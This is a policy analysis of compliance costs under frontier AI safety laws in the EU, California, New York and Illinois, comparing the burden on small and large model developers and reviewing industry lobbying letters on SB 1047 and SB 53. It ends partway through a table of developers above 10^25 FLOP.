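Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used leading language models to estimate one frontier developer's work under an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which still required outside audits. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $300 an hour, the first year would cost $321,000 to $843,000. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so even the highest estimate is less than 1 percent of the training cost. These estimates deserve as little weight as those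 in Rinehart's experiment on the federal reporting rule, for the same reason. Still, they came from a critic of the bill who thinks legislators play down compliance costs, and they are well below the 5,000 to 7,300 staff hours assumed for the three invented developers.

### Three developers compared

Development spending in the final table is three times the cost of the final training run. Experiments and other computing bring the cost to twice that of the run alone, a multiple near the middle of the range in Cottier and colleagues. Research staff make up the remaining third of the total.

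The revenue and headcount figures in the table are based roughly on real companies. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spent two to three times their revenue, so the two smaller developers in the table earn less than they spend on development. The largest developer's finances are closer to those of Anthropic in 2026, which earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The largest developer's revenue of $6 million per employee is near the $6.5 million that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for OpenAI.

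| | Near 10^25 | Near 10^26 | Near 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $22 million | $225 million | $2.2 billion |
| Development spending | $70 million | $700 million | $7 billion |
| Revenue | $50 million | $600 million | $30 billion |
| Employees | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Compliance cost | $1.9 million | $3.5 million | $5.0 million |
| Share of final run | 8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| **Share of development spending** | **2.7%** | **0.5%** | **0.07%** |
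| Share of revenue | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Share of staff time | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The smallest developer carries the heaviest relative burden on every measure. Compliance takes up a share of its staff time about 17 times the largest developer's. The ratio is about 38 for development spending and more than 200 for revenue. The revenue comparison is the least informative, because a young company's revenue mostly reflects how long it has been selling. A company that expects to lose money for several years pays for both compliance and chips with investors' money.

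For the smallest developer, $1.9 million is a noticeable expense but a small one next to its other risks. It rents about 22 million chip-hours a year, so the compliance cost is like adding eight or nine cents to the hourly price of a chip. Rental prices in the Grok 4 estimate vary by more than three times that amount, from $1.90 to $2.20. For the largest developers, the cost is negligible. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so $5 million would have covered a little over an hour of that spending.

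The smallest developer's percentage is also the most sensitive to the assumptions, because every extra $700,000 a year adds one percentage point. If the EU's cybersecurity duty required it to hire five security engineers at $300 an hour, its cost would rise by $2.7 million and the share to 6.6 percent. The same hires would add only 0.04 points for the largest developer. If the smallest developer qualified for the Code of Practice's exception to outside evaluation, which covers models similar to one already shown to be safe, it would save $300,000 and the share would fall to 2.3 percent. None of this applies to The Future Society's smallest case, a model of 10^24 FLOP, because the Act as passed does not presume systemic risk at that size.

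The gap in compliance burden between the smallest and largest developers will probably widen if the thresholds stay where they are. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP that costs $22 million today would cost about $11 million in early 2029. Compliance would then equal 17 percent of the final run's cost instead of 8 percent, unless testing and paperwork also became cheaper. The cost of the most expensive runs, however, has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so the leading developers' percentage keeps falling. Heim and Koessler argue that the growing burden on less wealthy developers is one reason to raise a threshold over time. They also see a reason to lower it, because better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

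## Are the costs mostly fixed?

Apart from security, the cost of complying with frontier AI laws grows slowly with the size of the model. The Future Society's figures imply that a model trained with ten times as much compute costs only about 31 percent more to test and document. But some compliance costs also grow with how many models a developer releases, how capable those models are, how many people use them and how many governments regulate them.

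### What each kind of work depends on

| Work | Roughly the same for every covered company | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Safety framework, copyright policy | Number of models |
| Evaluation | A basic testing team and its tools | Number of models and their capability |
| Security | Basic access controls and monitoring | Capability, staff and number of data centres |
| Incident reporting | On-call arrangements, legal procedures | Number of users and jurisdictions |
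| Outside review | A yearly check of company-wide controls | Number of models; jurisdictions that require a review |

Documentation costs depend more on the number of releases than on the size of each model. A company that releases five new models writes five transparency reports, whether each model cost $200 million or $2 billion to train.

Frequent releases can be expensive for a small company. The invented developer near 10^25 FLOP pays $1.9 million a year for one model, including $1.3 million for testing and outside evaluation and $600,000 for documents. If half the document cost also recurs with every model, three releases a year would cost $5.1 million, slightly more than the largest developer pays for one. If each model needed its own full training run, development spending would triple too, and compliance would take about 2.4 percent of it, close to the share for a single model. The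 share rises sharply only when the extra models are cheap variants of the first, which are also the models most likely to qualify for the Code of Practice's exception to outside evaluation.

More capable models can cost more to test, even when compute stays the same. Testers can stop early if a model fails simple hacking tasks, but if it succeeds, they have to find out how far its abilities go, and the developer has to build and test safeguards.

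The number of users matters mainly for incident reporting. A company needs someone on call however many users it has, but with more users it has more complaints and suspicious events to sort through to find the few it must report. The cost of that sorting probably grows with revenue.

### The cost elasticity

Cost elasticity is the percentage by which compliance cost rises when training compute rises by one percent. An elasticity of zero means that the cost is completely fixed, and an elasticity of one means that it grows in proportion to compute. For The Future Society's smallest and largest models, the calculation is:

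ln(€1,414,243 ÷ €823,662) ÷ ln(10^26 ÷ 10^24) = 0.54 ÷ 4.61 = 0.12

| Cost | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | 0 |
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 | 0.12 |
| External testing | €101,162 | €410,201 | 0.30 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 | 0.12 |

The elasticity rises from 0.08 between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to 0.16 between 10^25 and 10^26, because The Future Society assumed that only the largest models need a three-month external test. All of these numbers follow from assumptions about how long testing takes. The Future Society wrote that its assumed durations for internal testing were consistent with observed practice, but it gave no data on how testing time varies with compute.

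Compliance takes at most 1.34 percent of the investment in a model, so supporters of regulation can fairly call the cost small. Opponents can fairly call it regressive, because the share is about 19 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. That ratio is of little use in judging whether a company can afford to comply, since 19 times a very small percentage may still be small.

The Future Society assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, which is about two thirds of the investment in the smallest model. This assumption narrows the gap. If all of the investment had grown in proportion to compute, the smallest model's share would have been 58 times the largest's.

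### What would change the pattern

Compliance costs would be the same share of development spending for large and small developers only if they grew as fast as that spending. Testing costs are unlikely to grow that fast. Even if both kinds of testing doubled in cost with every tenfold increase in compute, which is faster than in The Future Society's schedule, the overall elasticity would rise to 0.21 and the smallest model's share would still be 12 times the largest's.

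Security spending could change the result far more, in either direction. The next table covers the three invented developers and leaves out the state audit and regulator charges, which depend on revenue and not directly on compute. It adds security spending in two ways. In the first case, the law requires each company to hire five security engineers at a total of $2.7 million a year. In the second, each company spends an extra 1 percent of its development budget on security.

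| | Near 10^25 | Near 10^26 | Near 10^27 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added security | $1.9 million (2.7%) | $2.7 million (0.4%) | $4.2 million (0.06%) | 0.17 |
| Five engineers each | $4.6 million (6.6%) | $5.4 million (0.8%) | $6.9 million (0.10%) | 0.09 |
| 1 percent of development spending | $2.6 million (3.7%) | $9.7 million (1.4%) | $74.2 million (1.1%) | 0.73 |

The percentages are shares of development spending. If each developer employs five engineers, the smallest developer's share is about 67 times the largest's. If spending is 1 percent of the budget, the smallest's share is 3.5 times the largest's, because the largest developer's costs rise so much. A security rule that requires more protection as models become more valuable to thieves could therefore make the burden more even, while a minimum standard for everyone would make it less even.

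The three states leave most such choices to the developer. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of their laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Regulators could still narrow developers' choices. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the decisions California faces as it begins implementation.

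Small developers could also face costs that depend on capability later. As training methods improve, a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP can gain abilities that once took 10^26. If the required tests and security depend on those abilities, its developer will face costs that only the leading companies face today, but with a much smaller budget.

### Why established developers may pay less extra

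The Future Society wrote that all the affected companies had already set up testing teams, and the five people in its estimate are in addition to those teams. A newcomer without a testing team has to pay for one as well.

If that team also has five people working all year at $300 an hour, it would raise the smallest developer's bill to $4.6 million, just as the five security engineers would. If the largest developer already does all the testing and outside evaluation it needs for its own reasons, its incremental cost would fall from $5 million to $1.4 million, which covers documents, the Illinois audit and the New York charge. The smallest developer's incremental cost would then be more than three times the largest developer's, before adjusting for size.

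Established developers may not all be so well prepared. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, cites two outside ratings of their practices. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. SaferAI rated companies' risk management, and the highest score was 34 percent. These ratings measure good practice, a higher standard than some of the legal duties, so a low score does not mean a company would break the law. But they suggest that some large developers would have to spend more on testing if regulators read the duties strictly.

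Companies' safety documents appear closer to what the rules require than their practices are. CSIS also cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of alignment between companies' published safety frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice. An established developer may therefore need little new documentation but still have a good deal of work to do on its practices.

### What smaller developers can reuse

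A newcomer can copy the structure, list of risks and definitions of dangerous capabilities from its competitors' published safety frameworks. It still has to decide what its own employees can carry out, because a framework written for a company of 5,000 may require tests and reviews that a company of 200 doesn't have the staff to do.

If published material halved the time spent on documents, the smallest hypothetical developer would save $300,000 of its $1.9 million in costs. Public benchmarks reduce preparation work, but a developer still has to run the tests on its own model and pay someone to interpret the results.

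Outside specialists can spread their own learning costs across clients. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023), written by two executives of a self-driving start-up, proposes "Compliance-as-a-Service", in which one company handles different countries' rules for many start-ups. Frontier auditors could work the same way. They will be scarce at first, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers also consider firms from neighbouring fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, which could build the necessary expertise before 2028.

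### How much four laws duplicate each other

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three state laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say Illinois adds to an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine see a de facto national standard. The separate deadlines, filings and fees support calling the laws a patchwork, while the content of the main documents supports calling them a national standard.

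The next table assumes that a large developer starts with the EU rules and then adds each state in turn.

| Law | What the developer can reuse | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Only its voluntary work | Technical documentation, copyright policy, data summary, evaluation, framework, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Most of the framework and tests | Public transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
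| New York RAISE Act | Framework, transparency reports, risk summaries | 72-hour incident reports, ownership statement, regulator's charge |
| Illinois | Nearly all of the work for New York | Yearly audit, a second regulator's charge, machine-readable transparency reports |

Latham & Watkins expect programmes built for California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine say Illinois's anonymous channel for employees also goes beyond California's rules. But California already requires companies to have confidential channels, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, so the extra work should be small.

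The EU's rules make a better starting point than California's because they cover more. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers risks to fundamental rights and risks from large-scale manipulation, which the state laws do not. The EU also requires developers to keep documents for ten years. Assessing models for Europe covers most of the subjects in the state frameworks. A developer that has prepared only for California still has to assess the additional risks and write the EU's technical documentation.

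Incident reports are harder to combine. A single serious event could require reports to the EU's AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new regulator, and the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois. Each law has its own definition of a reportable event and its own deadline. A company can prepare one account of the facts within the shortest deadline, but a lawyer still has to check it against each definition.

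Each state regulator's charge adds in full to a developer's costs. Latham & Watkins report that Illinois, like New York, will charge large developers pro rata fees for administering its law. If Illinois's regulator also cost $2 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay another $400,000. That would raise the estimated total for the developer near 10^26 FLOP from $3.5 million to $3.9 million. The two state charges and the audit would account for $1.2 million of that total, or 31 percent.

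Almost all of this duplication falls on large developers, because the state laws do not apply below 10^26 FLOP and exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework, the audit and the charges. The patchwork is therefore a weak argument that these laws harm the smallest developers, at least at the present thresholds. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue is worse off, because it takes on several fixed costs at once.

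### Following the strictest rule everywhere

Companies sometimes avoid duplication by applying the strictest rule in all their markets. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) explain that a company is more likely to sell one compliant product everywhere if the strict market is too large to abandon and making separate versions is expensive. For AI, a separate version may mean changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two systems.

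Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard across the United States, as many companies did worldwide with the EU's data protection law. This seems likely for safety frameworks and tests, which cover a whole company or model. It is less likely for audits and regulator charges, which a company has no reason to pay for in states that don't require them. Following a single strict standard costs more than following only the loosest law, but usually less than running a separate programme for each state.

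A federal law could remove more of the duplication. All three states let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, although Davis Polk describes New York's version as applying to incident reporting. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a federal law with weaker audit rules would not replace the Illinois audit this way. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would go further by overriding state laws on AI development for three years, CSIS reports. A developer would still have to pay for testing and documentation under the federal rules.

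Governments could also accept each other's documents. A different Illinois bill would have treated a developer as meeting one of its duties if it agreed to follow the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice (Illinois General Assembly). In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If states accepted a shared report instead of asking for their own, a developer could file once.

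Separate and unclear procedures can be expensive, as Wu and Liu found at PerceptIn, their self-driving company. Before a pilot project in a European city, the company set aside 20 working days for the regulatory process. It ended up spending 400 days, at a cost of $200,000 instead of $10,000, because each answer led to more questions. Across its projects, compliance cost an average of $344,000, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. That ratio does not carry over to frontier AI, because PerceptIn needed official permission to operate vehicles in public places and developers do not need permission to release a frontier model. But a small developer answering a regulator's questions for the first time might also underestimate how many rounds there will be.

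### Evidence from other industries

Wu and Liu also simulated two companies, each with a fixed compliance cost of $200,000 and a variable cost of 5 percent of revenue. Tripling the fixed cost turned the smaller company's 13 percent operating margin into a 7 percent loss, but only lowered the margin of the other company, which was ten times larger, from 22 to 20 percent. The simulation illustrates why fixed costs matter, but it cannot show that AI compliance costs are fixed, because Wu and Liu assumed that they were.

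Studies of other laws do have data on compliance costs. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), the economists Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimated how much of their wage bill US businesses spent on regulatory work between 2002 and 2014. They combined records of the jobs at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. By their main measure, the average business spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones.

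That pattern differs from a purely fixed cost, which would burden the smallest businesses most. A likely reason is that many US rules exempt small businesses. Frontier AI laws also have thresholds, so the heaviest relative burden should fall on companies just above them rather than on the smallest AI companies. The smallest invented developer spends the equivalent of 1.4 percent of its staff time on frontier AI rules alone, about the share of wages that the average US business spent complying with all regulation.

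Research on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, found larger losses among small companies. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies with more and less exposure to European customers, across 61 countries and 34 industries. Profits fell by an average of 8 percent at exposed companies, and by almost twice as much at small technology companies. It found no comparable loss at the largest technology companies. But these losses include lost income from uses of data that the law restricted, so they are much broader than compliance costs.

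The GDPR also changed which suppliers companies chose. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 popular websites. One week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising.

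Something similar could happen with AI models. A bank choosing a model may prefer a large developer because it trusts that developer's legal team, even if a smaller one complies equally well. The smaller developer would then lose sales without paying any more for compliance. Clear documentation might reduce this effect by making a less familiar supplier easier to check.

The closest comparison for the Illinois audit is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the Act requires listed US companies to assess their internal financial controls, and many must also have an auditor examine those controls. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), the Government Accountability Office compared audit fees among companies that had complied with the section. Companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for those worth more than $1 billion.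 The fees covered the whole audit, and small companies would probably have paid proportionately more even without the Act.

After regulators revised the requirements in 2007, the average annual cost of Section 404 for companies with the auditor's review fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, according to a 2009 study by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's review in 2010. However, *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies with an incentive to stay below the size limit invested less and paid more cash to shareholders. A developer close to $500 million in revenue or 10^25 FLOP could have a similar reason to stay below the threshold, although the compliance costs estimated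 here are small compared with the value of a better model.

Frontier AI differs from these cases mainly in how few companies it involves. Sarbanes-Oxley applied to thousands of companies, enough to support a large market in software, training and advice. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's data to count the largest models, and found only three trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. This is probably an undercount, since developers often keep their training compute secret, but the number of companies would still be small.

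With so few companies, auditors have fewer clients to spread their own fixed costs across. Suppose a specialised audit team costs $2 million a year, however many clients it has. Five clients would have to pay $400,000 each, while 50 would pay $40,000 each. The small number of companies also makes it hard to measure the effect of the laws. Researchers studied the GDPR's effects by comparing averages, but if one of five smaller developers closes or stops training large models, that method can't show whether the cause was regulation, a failed product or a lack of investors.

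## What have startups, investors and large developers told lawmakers?

With so few companies to study, lawmakers have had to rely on letters and testimony from people with a stake in the result. Much of this material concerns SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 that May, Fortune (2024) reported, and startups and investors spent the summer trying to stop it.

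### The startups' argument, step by step

On 21 June 2024 Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains young companies, sent legislators a letter signed by more than 140 founders of AI startups, according to Gardiner and Korte's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). In August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and two groups representing investors and startups sent longer letters. Between them, they argued that legal uncertainty would lead to an advantage for the largest companies.

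The uncertainty came from what the June version of the bill would have made developers promise. It required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and a risk assessment certified under penalty of perjury. a16z (2024) objected that the bill's only explanation of reasonable assurance was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. There were also no agreed safety tests, so a developer and its auditor could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had complied.

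A company in that position spends more on lawyers and takes people away from building products. a16z expected startups to pay outside counsel for work that large companies do in-house. It also expected the lawyers to recommend listing every conceivable risk, which would make the reports less informative. NVCA (2024), the trade association for US venture investors, wrote that compliance has an "outsized impact" on small teams devoted entirely to one new technology.

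Investors would then become more cautious. The bill allowed fines of 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. Engine (2024), a non-profit that speaks for startups, argued that such penalties on model development would push companies into other work. Startups that only use other companies' models would also lose, because fewer developers would compete to supply them. This last argument is the strongest part of the case, since it holds even if the bill applied to no startups.

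Critics also argue that such rules favor established companies. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, called the bill a "regressive tax" on AI innovation and "blatant regulatory capture." Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, had told senators in March that the bill would limit competition. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made a similar point in November 2026 about a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to EconoTimes.

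### Would SB 1047 have applied to startups?

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it would not. Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill covered a new model only if training it used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, and that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26. The large companies that might reach it had already promised the White House to do safety testing. Y Combinator's letter had suggested that a developer could go to jail for failing to foresee a misuse. Wiener responded that this would not happen, because perjury means knowingly lying.

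a16z answered that even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above $100 million. Its evidence was that several companies in its portfolio had *raised* well over that amount, which is different from spending it on computing for one model. NVCA's figures suggest that few startups came close. It counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. The average hides a few very rich companies, but a typical startup on that list could not have paid for one covered model with all the money it had raised.

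The bill's text also addresses some of the other objections. Midha asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data and failed training runs. The June text, published by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined it as the cost of the training compute at average cloud prices. a16z claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the same text defined a developer as someone whose own training or fine-tuning passed a compute threshold.

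a16z was right that fine-tuning had no minimum cost. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have had the full duties, and at the $22 million per 10^25 FLOP estimated earlier, that is about $66 million of computing. The firm then weakened the point by claiming that three existing models already exceeded this threshold. It had compared the compute used to train those models from scratch with a limit that applied only to fine-tuning.

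Both a16z and Engine warned that cheaper computing would bring more startups above the computing threshold over time. This was a weak objection to SB 1047, because the bill covered a new model only if training it also cost more than $100 million. Training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million on the earlier estimate. If computing prices keep halving every 2.1 years, that cost will fall below $100 million in about two and a half years, and the bill would no longer have covered a model of that size. The objection applies better to SB 53, which has no minimum training cost. More small developers will reach its threshold as prices fall, although those with $500 million or less in revenue will have only the lighter duties.

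Most of these letters describe drafts that later changed. The bill was "amended substantially" by an Assembly committee in mid-August, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who still opposed it. Lovely notes in *Lies and deception* that one amendment replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care", a lower standard. NVCA's letter of 6 August was out of date when it was sent, because it attacked a test for "hazardous capability" that the June text had already replaced with one for "critical harm". NVCA (2024) still opposed the bill after the August amendments, and asked Newsom to veto it in a second letter on 12 September.

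Counting letters and signatures also overstates the number of independent voices. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto has signatures from a partner at a16z and a director at Chamber of Progress, as well as software engineers, a Stanford professor and a retired person.

### A narrower bill and different opponents

SB 53 drew opposition from a different group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) does not list Y Combinator, a16z, NVCA or Engine among the bill's registered opponents. They may have lobbied in other ways, but their main objections no longer applied. SB 53 has no perjury certification, no duty to be able to shut a model down and no standard of reasonable assurance. It requires large developers to describe their own approach to risk and follow it.

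The opponents who did register were mostly general business and technology associations. Legislators had already responded to their concerns by removing the independent audit requirement, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and letting developers keep their reports on internal use confidential. They had also raised the revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million, which helped developers with revenue between those figures. Those developers are large enough to train a frontier model but small enough for fixed costs to matter.

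The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, a network of technology executives, still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, they called quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary, wanted more flexibility when a company is still investigating an incident after 15 days, and asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. These objections are practical, but two are overstated. The bill lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule for the summaries, and the associations described $1 million as the fine for a paperwork error when it is the maximum for any violation.

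The associations' main complaint contradicts the startups' case. They thought the bill should apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build a dangerous model. Newsom's expert working group had made the same criticism of size limits. Removing the revenue limit would have extended the framework and quarterly summary requirements to smaller developers and raised their costs.

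### The supporters' case

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters of SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, such as publishing a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. Its best argument was that developers may be tempted to cut back their safety work as competition grows, and a law that binds all large developers removes the advantage of doing so. Anthropic also approved of the lighter treatment for smaller companies, and said it would have preferred a federal law.

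This is evidence that the added cost is low for companies like Anthropic, but not that it would be low for a newcomer with no testing team. The "many other" companies may also have more to do than Anthropic suggested, since the ratings described earlier found substantive testing for dangerous capabilities at only three of seven developers.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project made the claim quoted earlier, that the duties were minimal compared with what large companies did voluntarily. The long list of other supporters is mostly non-profits and unions, but it includes a few small technology companies, such as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant.

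Small companies that build on other people's models have a further reason to want rules for the developers of those models. If a developer does not document what its model can do, every customer has to test it. If 1,000 small companies each spend 20 hours testing the same model, they spend 20,000 hours in total, much of which the developer could save them by spending 200 hours on a good guide. For this reason, some European small-business groups wanted duties on large model developers during the negotiations on the AI Act, which now includes such a duty.

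### New York and the European Union

Industry statements about New York's RAISE Act contain less about costs. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the Act as a reason for New York City to consider whether it needed its own AI laws. The Chamber's testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), reports that most small businesses in New York worry about a patchwork of state rules on AI and privacy. This finding doesn't measure costs, and nearly all of those businesses use AI models without training any.

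In September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the US think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation and its €31 billion estimate, published a case against the EU AI Act titled *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of the models used in Europe. Seven of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP are American, and only one is European. Chinese companies sell little in Europe, so Nagrath expects them to spend the money they save on catching up.

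Nagrath's figures support the opposite conclusion if compliance costs are mostly fixed. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic. If all 12 developers sold in Europe and paid about the same to comply, the seven American companies would pay 58 percent of the total. Their costs would be lower relative to their European business than those of the other five developers.

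The article's only money figures are for fines and revenue. Nagrath gives a maximum fine of 7 percent of worldwide turnover, which for Microsoft would be about $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it expected from AI. But that limit applies to banned uses such as social scoring. The limit for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is 3 percent, or about $8.5 billion. That is still a daunting sum for a company that earns most of its revenue from other businesses, but a company that complies does not pay it.

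### Four tests of the testimony

The table shows whether each statement gives a figure for compliance costs, names the duties that cause those costs, comes from a company the law covers, and describes the final text. For SB 1047, the final text is the version Newsom vetoed.

| Statement | Cost figure | Names duties | From a covered company | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator founders, SB 1047 | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
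| a16z, SB 1047 | No | Yes | No, an investor | No |
| NVCA (August letter), SB 1047 | No | Yes | No, an investors' group | No |
| Engine, SB 1047 | No | Yes | No, a startup group | No |
| California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet, SB 53 | No | Yes | Only through members | Yes |
| Anthropic, SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure AI Project, SB 53 | No | Yes | No, an advocacy group | Partly |
| ITIF, EU AI Act | No, only fines | Yes | No, a think tank | Yes |

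None of the eight gives a cost figure, and neither did the trade associations that called the federal estimate of 5,000 hours too low. Companies could not know the full cost of a law that had not yet taken effect, but several had written safety frameworks and tested models for years and could have reported how long that took. In *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislative staff estimate that the state's Office of Emergency Services will need perhaps a few million dollars a year. The letters from both sides that precede this estimate include no equivalent for developers.

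All eight statements name duties, so they help in deciding what to measure, but they are much less useful for estimating how large the cost is. The test of coverage is harsh on startups, since a founder may reasonably fear a law that will apply in three years. Still, a16z's evidence that startups have little money left for lawyers was an article about the losses of OpenAI, which is far from a typical startup.

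*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The study counted citations, so a company that described its own costs without citing anything would have appeared to offer no evidence.

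### Do large developers back these laws to burden their rivals?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defines regulatory capture as the process by which an industry comes to dominate the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Midha's capture claim is that frontier AI laws serve large developers because smaller ones cannot afford to comply. Large developers plausibly have a motive to seek such laws. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that compliance has substantial fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily, and that established companies may lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

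Good evidence of regulatory capture would be a record showing that a large developer asked for a particular duty, that legislators added it, and that it fell on smaller competitors without doing much for safety. A motive is not evidence that capture happened, and neither is a law that one company likes, a point that Tran and colleagues take from earlier research on capture.

The public record on SB 53 contains nothing like that. The changes legislators made in response to industry mostly removed duties or exempted more companies. Anthropic supported a law that costs it little and holds its competitors to the same standard, and it was open about wanting that. But those competitors are other large developers, because smaller ones are exempt from the framework. Anthropic's letter is consistent with both commercial self-interest and sincere concern about safety, and probably reflects some of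 each.

Opponents of the capture theory reply that large companies fought these laws. Meta and Google wrote to legislators against SB 1047, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). OpenAI also opposed it and argued for federal action instead, according to a Longterm Wiki summary of Wiener's response. Their opposition suggests that these companies did not expect the bill to protect them from startups.

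The reply is a strong argument against the idea of a single industry plan, but a narrower version of that idea could still be true. Large developers have different interests, so one could gain from a law that hurts another. Meta, for example, released its models' weights for anyone to modify, so a bill that made developers responsible for some modified copies threatened it more than a company that kept its weights private. A company may also oppose a law because of its total cost and still end up in a better position than its smaller rivals once the law passes.

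There is clearer evidence that large companies have tried to move costs onto smaller ones, but they did it by resisting duties on models. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU during the AI Act negotiations to regulate companies that build on general-purpose models instead of those that develop them. Many of the companies that build on them are small. More recently, AI companies have asked the US government for relief from regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

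A law can also favour large companies even if none of them lobbied for it, because a mostly fixed cost is a greater burden on a small developer.

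## Which smaller developers do the laws reach?

The EU's strictest duties can currently apply to only a few smaller developers, and the state laws' duties appear to apply to none. Both are likely to reach more smaller developers as computing keeps getting cheaper, because the thresholds are fixed numbers of FLOP.

### Developers above 10^25 FLOP

The most detailed public list comes from Epoch AI, which by mid-2025 had identified 33 models from 12 developers that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

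| Developer | Models on the list | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
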